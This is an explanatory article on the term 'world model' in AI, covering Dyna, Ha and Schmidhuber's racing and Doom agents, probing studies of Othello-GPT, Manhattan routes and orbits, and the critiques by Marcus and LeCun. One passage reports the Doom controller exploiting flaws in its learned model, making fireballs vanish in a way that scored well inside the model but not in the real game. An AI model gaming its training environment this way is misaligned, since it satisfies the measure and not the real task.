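# "World model" in AI: what the term means and whether AI systems model reality

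## What a world model is, and an agent that trained inside one

A world model is a model of some part of the world that a machine contains or consults. A robot might use one to predict what would happen to a cup before pushing it. Researchers in robotics, video generation, language modelling and reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) use the term to mean different things. The computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li called it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, the company she co-founded. She pointed out that people apply it both to a video generator that produces physically impossible flames and to a physics engine that simulates combustion correctly.

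The World Labs essay sorts the systems by output. Renderers produce pixels, simulators produce world states that other programs can compute on, and planners produce actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) objects that the same internal model could produce all three outputs, so sorting by output doesn't establish what that model is. Fei-Fei Li partly agrees, since she expects the three kinds of system to merge. Describing what is inside a system requires a different distinction, between representing how things are and predicting how they will change.

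### States and transitions

The state of a world is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next. For a robot in a six-by-nine grid maze whose walls never move, the state is just the square the robot occupies. A system that holds "row 2, column 5" somewhere in its memory represents that state.

A transition model describes how actions change the state. For example, the action RIGHT takes the robot from row 2, column 5 to row 2, column 6, unless a wall is there, in which case the robot stays put. On a slippery floor, the model would give probabilities, perhaps 0.9 for moving and 0.1 for staying. This is usually written p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. A state representation and a transition model can each exist without the other. The dot on a phone's map represents the phone's current location but predicts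 nothing. A printed table of every move in the maze gives the result of each move, with no record of where the robot is now.

Agents seldom receive the state directly. The robot's camera may show the same view of a corridor from four different squares, and then the robot has to infer its square from what it saw and did earlier. To account for this, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adds a second probability, p(o | s), the chance of an observation o in state s. Zhu's definition of a world model is broad and includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) lists at least six kinds of research object now called world models, from predictors of future video to engines for making synthetic training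 data.

### A definition for the inside of a network

For one of these senses, the representation of a state inside a neural network, there is a definition precise enough to test. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The living room is the world, w. A camera turns the room into an image, α(w). The first part of the control network, f₁, turns the image into activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, and the rest of the network turns those into motor commands. Now imagine a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The plan is a drastically simplified version of the room, φ(w). The network contains a world model if some simple function g reads the plan off the activations, whatever state the room is in:

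g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In experiments, g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact about the world from the activations. A linear probe may use only a weighted sum of them. The restriction to simple functions is important because a sufficiently elaborate g could work out the floor plan by itself from any activations that preserved the image. Experimenters would then learn about g from its success, but very little about the network. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, which Li and colleagues allow for.

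Even a simple g can succeed when the network hasn't computed the position. Suppose the maze had no walls or outer edge, and a network were given the robot's list of moves. The robot's column would be its starting column plus the number of RIGHTs minus the number of LEFTs, which is a weighted sum of the input. A linear probe would find the position in the activations of almost any network that passed its input along, including one with random weights. With the walls back, the sum fails, because a move into a wall changes nothing, and whether a given RIGHT hit a wall depends on all the moves before it. If a linear probe can still read off the position, the network has done some of the computation needed to track it.

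Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no function h, from a class as simple as g's, can compute the same answer directly from the raw input, meaning that no such h satisfies h(α(w)) = φ(w). This condition matters beyond toy cases. Counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear map of relations such as country to capital, before any network processes them. A theorem of Floris Takens implies that for many systems with n dimensions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity already contains a smooth copy of the full state. An experimenter who found that copy inside a network trained on the readings might easily conclude that the network had created it.

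They add two conditions. The world model is "emergent" if nobody can read it just as simply off the output. A network whose task is to report sentiment fails this condition, because its output already states the sentiment. The world model is "causal" if changing it changes what the network does. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they overwrite some activations and watch the output. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network that predicted Amazon reviews one character at a time. When they fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and when they fixed it at another, the network wrote unfavourable text.

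This definition covers states but not transitions, and it disregards performance. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but Li and colleagues see no point in saying that the table has a model of the game. As they mention in a footnote, an odd consequence is that the system that popularized the phrase "world model" need not contain one in their sense.

### From Craik to Dyna

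The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism may carry a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, so that it can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. For Craik, a model could share a structure of relations with its object without looking like it. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations of various frequencies so that their sum follows the water level. He also granted that every working model differs from its object and so must break down somewhere.

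Early AI researchers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, could answer questions about blocks on a table, but nobody managed to extend the method to messier places, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on it. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his claim that "the world is its own best model." A robot has less need to remember its surroundings if it can look at them again. Brooks did accept some internal representations, though people often think he rejected them all. The retrospective *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his later correction, in which he allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world" and said he had objected to the traditional schemes.

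A machine can learn a model instead of having one built by hand. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is an early, clear example of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains using a model that predicts what its actions will do. Dyna moves through the world and records, for each state and action, the state and reward that followed. Between real moves it makes hypothetical ones, looking up the outcomes in its records. After either kind of move, from state x to state y with reward r, the same learning rule shifts the estimated value of x towards r + γe(y), where e(y) is the estimated value of y and γ is a discount for delay.

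In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton ran Dyna in a six-by-nine maze with a reward only at the goal. With no hypothetical moves, each trip taught the system about one more step of the route, counting back from the goal. With 100 hypothetical moves for every real one, it generally had the best route by its fourth trip. He then tried a maze in which the short path closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. One version of Dyna almost stopped collecting rewards. Two others found the detour after about 800 steps, so their outdated models only delayed them. Both mazes were small enough to list in a table, and Sutton told the system which square it was on, so Dyna's world model had to predict changes but didn't have to work out the current state.

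Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Munich at the same time, took on that harder problem. His paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* joined two recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. The model network learned to predict the agent's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals. The controller network chose the actions and learned from errors traced back through the model. Schmidhuber recognized that the model might be wrong, or that the controller might settle into repeating one action, so that the model never learned what the others would do. He suggested rewarding the agent when the model's predictions didn't match what happened, which he called adaptive curiosity. The results were modest, and on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the best ones came from replacing the learned model with equations the experimenters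 had written.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car

Twenty-eight years later, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the same plan to images. Their first task was a video game that shows a car from above on a randomly generated track and rewards the agent for covering the track quickly. The game counts as solved when the agent averages a score of 900 over 100 trials. They first had an agent act randomly for 10,000 runs and recorded every frame and action. They then trained three components on these recordings, one after another.

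The first component was an image compressor, a variational autoencoder with about 4.3 million parameters. It compressed each frame into a code z of 32 numbers and learned by rebuilding the frame from that code. The second was a recurrent predictor with about 420,000 parameters. It took the current code, the action and its own internal state h, and produced a probability distribution over the next code, P(z′ | a, z, h). Neither component had access to the reward. The third, the controller, had only 867 parameters and computed steering, acceleration and braking as weighted sums of z and h. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with an evolutionary method, which tries many variants and creates new ones from those that score best.

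Together, z and h are a compressed stand-in for the state, and the predictor is a transition model over these codes.

A controller that received only the compressed frame z scored 632 ± 251, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a layer to that controller raised the score to 788 ± 141. The original controller, without the extra layer, reached 906 ± 21 when it also received the predictor's internal state h. That score solved the task and beat the best entry on the public leaderboard, which had 838. The extra-layer result shows that a more capable controller accounts for only part of the gain. The comparison cannot separate foresight from memory, because h holds information about both the likely next frame and all the frames so far, and either would help a driver.

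The racing controller in this paper practised in the real game. It did not plan ahead or learn from laps simulated by the world model. Accounts of the paper often confuse this experiment with its other one.

### The agent that trained inside its model

The agent that trained inside a world model was a different one, and it played a scene from *Doom*. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent dodges left or right. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solved. This time the predictor also learned to forecast whether the agent would die in the next frame, which let it replace the whole game during training. At each step, the controller chose an action, and the predictor generated the next code and whether the agent died, without using any real frames. Ha and Schmidhuber put the controller into the actual game only after training.

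Whether this worked depended on a setting called the temperature. The predictor assigns probabilities to possible next codes, and the program draws one at random. At a temperature near zero, it almost always draws a likely code. Above one, it draws unlikely codes more often than their predicted probabilities. The scores below come from controllers trained at five temperatures, with the spread across trials after the ± sign.

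| Temperature in training | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | none | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was nearly perfect inside the model and worse than random play outside it. Starting to shoot is an abrupt event, and at low temperature the predictor never generated a future in which it happened. The monsters in the model therefore never fired, and the controller learned to survive in a room without danger. In other early runs, fireballs did begin to form, but the agent found ways of moving that made them vanish, which no player could do in *Doom*. It could do this because the controller read the predictor's internal state directly and evolution kept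 whatever scored well, including movements that pushed the predictor into situations unlike any in its training data, where its forecasts were wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this story under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Raising the temperature made the model's errors harder to exploit, because a trick that depends on one precise wrong forecast fails when the forecast keeps changing. With too much randomness, though, the controller learns less, as the last trained row shows. The best controller, trained at a temperature of 1.15, survived an average of 1,092 steps, well above the threshold, even though the model could not track the number of monsters. Scores inside the model were highest at 0.10, so it took trials in the real game to show that 1.15 was better. For that reason, "trained entirely inside its own dream" is true of the controller's 1,088 parameters but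 not quite true of the whole procedure.

Later systems kept this approach but changed its components. PlaNet (2019), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, had no trained controller. At each step it sampled many sequences of actions, predicted the reward of each in its compressed code, took the first action of the best sequence and started again. DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2020, mastered Go, chess, shogi and a suite of Atari games with a transition model that learned to predict only the reward, the value of a position and the policy, meaning which moves to prefer. That training doesn't require MuZero's internal state to match the board, so it could represent two different positions identically if they had the same prospects and the same good moves. Hafner's Dreamer returned to training a controller on imagined experience, but, as *A Survey of Reinforcement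 Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, it merged the compressor and the predictor into one jointly trained object. It also kept collecting real experience as the agent improved, which Ha and Schmidhuber had recommended for harder tasks. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, handled more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings and learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples. Its successor, Dreamer 4, released later that year, learned to collect diamonds from recorded play alone, practising inside its model and playing the actual game only when the researchers tested it.

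### Whether predicting text requires a model of the world

Engineers deliberately built a world model into each of these systems. Whether language models have one is contested, because no part of them was designed to be one. Their basic training is next-token prediction, in which a network is given a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. Zhu observes that text is full of actions and their consequences, so this task could indirectly teach a network about transitions.

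Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that text alone cannot teach meaning. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything the islanders talk about. It then cuts the cable and poses as one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, so they conclude that the octopus could not learn meaning from the signals alone.

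Bender and Koller's argument is weakest where it assumes that words carry too little of the outside world's structure for a learner to recover it. The octopus overheard two people's chatter, whereas a language model's training text contains survival manuals, and today's chatbots will give sensible advice about bears. Craik's tide predictor also models the tides without touching the sea. Bender and Koller can reply that shared structure is not reference, since nothing ties the octopus's signal for "coconut" to coconuts. That may be right, and it would save their claim about meaning, but it doesn't answer Li and colleagues' question, which is only whether a simple function can recover the state of some world from the model's activations.

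On the other side, Quanta Magazine names Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among the experts who think that large language models must contain something like Craik's small-scale model. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever produced it. He gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer on the last page. To predict that name reliably, a reader has to have followed the plot.

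Sutskever's argument depends on what counts as a "good enough" predictor. Training rewards a low average error over an enormous number of words, and the murderer's name is only one of them, so a network can lower the average a long way by learning the habits of the genre. The argument is right that the network has to generalise, because no lookup table could hold every possible novel, but rules of thumb generalise too. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers tend to find something more like "bags of heuristics" inside these networks than one consistent model. The argument describes a perfect predictor, and it doesn't show how close to perfect a network must come before the shortcuts stop working.

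The pseudonymous writer janus gave a third account in "Simulators", a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong. It treats GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, as a transition model whose state is the text so far. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, a program draws one and appends it, and the longer text becomes the new state. Some characters in the text pursue goals or tell lies. On this view, it is a mistake to ascribe those goals to GPT, much as it would be a mistake to say that the laws of physics wanted a storm to take a certain path. According to janus, GPT has learned how the processes that generate text behave, with any one author or character as a special case.

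This argument is weakest when it moves from text to the process that produced it. GPT is a transition model over text almost by definition, but the claim that it models the people who wrote the text is much larger. Different processes can produce the same text, and a network that matched the text might not follow any of them when given a prompt unlike it. Companies also train their chatbots further by reward, after which the most likely continuation is no longer the one a human author would have written. The larger claim is hard to check with ordinary prose, because nobody can write down the author's true state. It is easier to check with a board game, where the state is a list of discs and squares, which is why so much of the evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves.

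## What tests on Othello, taxi routes and orbits found inside sequence models

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but finding out who holds them takes some work because a disc can change colour many times.

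In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer version of GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games. Each game was a string of up to 60 symbols, each standing for the square where a player put a disc. Nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4, that discs have colours or that they can flip. The network's only task was to predict the next symbol.

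After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move in an unseen game was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second version, trained on about 112,000 human championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

Memorization might have explained the first result, so Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, from the training data. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%. The training data may have included some of the same board positions, since different orders of play can lead to the same position, but it contained none of the move sequences that start with C5.

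They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, with one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer of the trained network, against about 26% on an untrained one. That gap matters because a probe that was working out the board by itself from the list of moves should have done about as well on the untrained network.

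### Flipping one disc

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations. To change a white disc on E6 to black, for example, they started partway through the network and adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black and the rest of the board as unchanged. The next layer partly restored the white disc because it also used activations from earlier moves, so they repeated the adjustment at every remaining layer.

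The test compares the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If there are eight legal moves, it takes the network's top eight predictions and counts the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention also cut average errors from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could produce, where the network could not have learned from examples what to play.

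The linear probes had failed because of the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so its predictions depend on whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", which swap after every turn. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white. Interventions also became simpler, because adding one fixed vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc. This cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

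Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the sense that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later defined, at least for board states. A simple function can read the board from the network's activations but not from the list of moves, and changing those activations changes the output. The experiments don't show whether the network also computes the board that a possible move would produce.

The network can't compute the current board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would, because eight layers are too few for 60 successive updates. Nanda and colleagues also compared the earliest layer at which the board was correct with the earliest at which the predicted moves were. From about move 30, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. But editing the network's internal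 board after move 30 still changed its predictions, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board.

"OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", a 2024 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous jylin04 and colleagues, argued that the network works out the board from many separate rules, each covering a limited range of situations. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4, with an opposing disc on B4 and one of their own on C4, the disc on B4 becomes theirs. This is better evidence about how the network computes the board state than about whether it represents one, though people often cite it as evidence against a world model. It does give a reason to expect failures in positions that the rules cover badly.

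In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard retrained seven language models on the same games, the newest being Qwen2.5 from 2024. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves at once, so testing only single moves can miss substantial weaknesses.

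### Two routes to the same corner

In some games, a program can almost always choose legal moves without keeping a record of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four variant in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will choose legally in more than 99% of positions. The paper proposes a stricter test than checking whether moves are legal.

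Suppose two taxis are heading for the same hotel. One has gone a block east and then a block north, the other a block north and then a block east, and both are now at the same corner. Any route open to one is open to the other, since the streets ahead don't depend on how a taxi arrived. In general, if two sequences lead to the same state, the same continuations must be possible after both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, also shows that any two different states, in a description with no redundant ones, differ in at least one possible continuation, though the difference may appear only after many steps.

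Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One network was trained only on shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. For the same-state test, they took two routes to one intersection, sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first route, and checked whether it gave every step at least a 1% probability after the second. If any step fell below 1%, the pair scored zero. They also simulated detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a different legal one.

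| Routes in training | Valid next turn | Same-state score (best is 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

Linear probes identified the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time for all three networks. Someone using only a probe would have concluded that each network tracked the taxi's location. But when Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct directions, at the rate the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

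The random-walk network failed the same-state test half the time, but a 10% detour rate did not hurt its performance. The test apparently detects inconsistencies too small to matter at that rate. Even when random turns replaced 75% of the network's choices, 74% of its routes were valid.

Its advantage probably comes from the wrong turns in its training data, since efficient routes contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. It also trained on more data, 91 million routes against 2.9 million for the shortest-route network. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the network with simulated traffic trained on 31 million routes and did no better than the shortest-route network.

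Othello-GPT showed the same split. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on the same-state test, and the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. With 10% random detours, 97% of the random-game version's games were legal throughout, compared with only 5% of the championship version's. Here too, there were far more random games than championship games, and Adam Karvonen's 2024 chess study suggests that the number of games matters. He trained a small network on 16 million human games, and a linear probe could read about 99% of the squares. Human games can apparently teach a network the board if there are enough of them, although reading squares with a probe is an easier test than the same-state test.

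### Orbits and the law of gravity

Kepler could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict its position. Newton explained the orbit with his law of gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses didn't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits could also learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind GPT, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

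They then fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on a new task with a small amount of data. The new task was to predict the force on each planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Many formulas fit a handful of examples, so the one a network learns reveals its inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to infer from limited data. If the network had based its predictions on the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and velocities), it should have learned the true law easily.

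When the network was given the true forces at 1% of points on the orbits of our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, then used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three didn't include the distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that received the true state and copied the nearest examples, the program found Newton's law every time.

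That last comparison is a little unfair to the network. A light planet's orbit doesn't depend on the planet's mass, so no method can infer the mass, or the size of the force, from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues compensated by including two known forces from each test system, but the simple method was given the masses. The experiment on our solar system avoids this problem because they rescaled each planet's forces to a maximum of one. The network did badly there too.

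They ran a smaller version with three commercial language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told each model that the positions were those of a planet orbiting the sun, gave it ten force values without identifying them as forces, and asked it to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems and used one style of prompt, so it is weak evidence about how well those models could calculate a force if asked for one directly.

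The same study suggests that networks trained on Othello may learn enough about the board to predict legal next moves without learning its full state. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board, the boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the right next moves. Othello training also helped with a different task. A transformer with that training correctly judged which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without it.

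Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) attribute the orbit result to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the symbols for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the symbols' internal codes with an R² of only 0.86. A network with such imprecise positions would have trouble computing distances, and even more trouble computing forces.

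Their first change was therefore to use continuous coordinates. This alone made long predictions unstable, with small errors growing until the planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the past positions during training to make the network tolerate its own mistakes. The third change was to show it only the two latest positions. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

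r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. To do better than that, the network has to supply the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

In the network given two positions, a linear probe could read the force from the activations with an R² of about 0.999. In the network given 100 positions, the R² for force was about 0.9, but the probe could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. This second network was fitting a curve to past positions, as Kepler did, and it predicted better than the Newtonian network because using many points averages out the noise.

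This shows that a transformer can represent force, which the earlier result had put in doubt. But the finding is weaker than it looks, because the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the output, so any network that predicts well from two positions comes close to containing it automatically. Liu and colleagues also gave every sun the same mass. If the masses had varied, as they did in the original study, two positions wouldn't have been enough to determine the force. They also used only probes to look for force and didn't fine-tune the network to see which law it would infer, so the original finding about inductive bias still stands.

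### Language models trained on ordinary text

A language model trained on ordinary text could have a model of the real world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of places and historical figures to Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, and trained linear probes on the activations. The probes could estimate the places' latitude and longitude and when the people died. When plotted, the estimated locations form a recognizable world map.

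The usual objection is that ordinary word statistics already contain such a map. In 2009 the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the relative positions of American cities using only how newspapers used their names, because nearby cities tend to appear in similar contexts. Gurnee and Tegmark's maps were more accurate in larger models, but a larger model might just hold the same statistics more precisely. In any case, the maps contain only fixed facts, and a model could have them all and still lose track of a cup that someone moves from one room to another.

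Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested this. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being put in, taken out or moved around, and then break off at a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". A model that updated its world model as it processed the text would already have every object's location by then. Global probes tested whether the activations at the last word showed which box each object was in. Local probes tested the same activations only for whether an object was in the box named in the final phrase.

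In CodeLlama-13B, a model from 2023, the global probes scored under 0.3 on objects that the text had mentioned, where chance was about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. The model seems to gather the facts about a box only when the text requires them. A transformer can do this because the whole text stays available to it, much as Rodney Brooks's robots could look at the room again. However, the probes read one word at a time, so they would miss a record spread over many words.

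Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles "remove" by tagging the object, regardless of which box is named. They predicted that this would cause two mistakes. First, if a peach is removed from one box and later put in another, the old tag would still make the model leave the peach out. CodeLlama-13B did this 62% of the time, but the larger Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, did it only 1% of the time. Second, if the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, the model would treat it as gone from Box 3. This happened 84% of the time in the smaller model and 49% in the larger. The peach test is fairer, because an instruction to remove an object from a box it isn't in might confuse a person too.

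Vafa and colleagues had found similar inconsistency in puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its same-state score was 0.21, and the seven other models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

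Models look more capable when tested on more natural texts. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, and asked people and models where one of the objects ended up. People answered correctly 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the format, and did worse as the number of objects and moves grew. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were almost always right however complicated the story, and replacing the objects' names with invented words made little difference. The people had 40 seconds to read each story, whereas the models could use the full text while answering. A model could answer these questions by finding the object's last move in the text, so the high scores don't show that the models keep a running record of where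 everything is.

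## The case that language models lack world models, and the alternatives trained on video

In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the central defect of language models is their lack of a running record of the world. He defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of a set of things in some slice of the world. An ant has one, because it updates an estimate of its own position as it wanders and can then walk straight home. So does a video game, which stores where each character is and what they carry. Marcus's definition is about states, and in a footnote he distinguishes a world model from a transition model, which he suspects will not be enough for general intelligence.

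Most of Marcus's evidence comes from chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game that a reader sent him. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, got o3 to play illegally after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus argues that a model can imitate the opening because its training data contains it many times, but the middle of a game is usually new and the model has no board to consult. Outside chess, xAI's Grok 3 lost at tic-tac-toe and didn't notice that the game was over.

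These examples are now about a year and a half old. In August 2025, o3 won a chess tournament for language models on Kaggle's Game Arena, although the rules allowed a few retries after an illegal move. That same month Marcus wrote that GPT-5 still had the problem, again citing Acher. In an earlier exchange, Scott Alexander pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that newer versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's previous lists. Marcus answered that the underlying problem, the lack of a world model, remained. Single mistakes can't settle that dispute, but researchers can measure stability, which is part of Marcus's definition.

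*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, developed from questions that some model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. This is the kind of instability Marcus describes, though much less of it than his examples suggest. Random errors alone may explain the lower score, since a system that got 3% of its answers wrong at random would get five in a row right 86% of the time.

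Marcus also argues that nobody can point to where a language model stores what it knows about a person, as they could with a database. That makes the model hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the model stores nothing. Nobody could point to the board in Othello-GPT either until researchers trained a probe to find it. Marcus accepts Othello as the one solid exception and says nobody had found a world model for a more complicated game, but Karvonen had found one for chess a year earlier, in a small network trained only on chess games. The box experiments by Tang and colleagues support Marcus better, because gathering facts only on demand doesn't meet his definition. However, a model that can reread the text may not need a persistent record.

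### LeCun's two arguments

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to build an alternative to language models. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), it had about a dozen staff and no product by early June, so it has only research to show so far.

LeCun's first argument is that text carries too little information about the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He usually supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model is trained on about the same amount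 of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

This comparison is flawed because bytes measure how much data arrives, not how much a learner can learn from it. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and LeCun's own designs discard most of the detail. Blind children also learn how objects behave. Still, he seems to be right about where language models are weak. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. But today's leading models also train on images, so a shortage of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

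The second argument is that errors compound. If every token that a language model produces has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000.

The formula holds only if errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to undo. A model that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. If such a task takes a million tokens, a model that never corrected itself could make only one harmful error per 1.4 million tokens, on average, to succeed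 half the time. Models are much more likely to make many errors and repair most of them.

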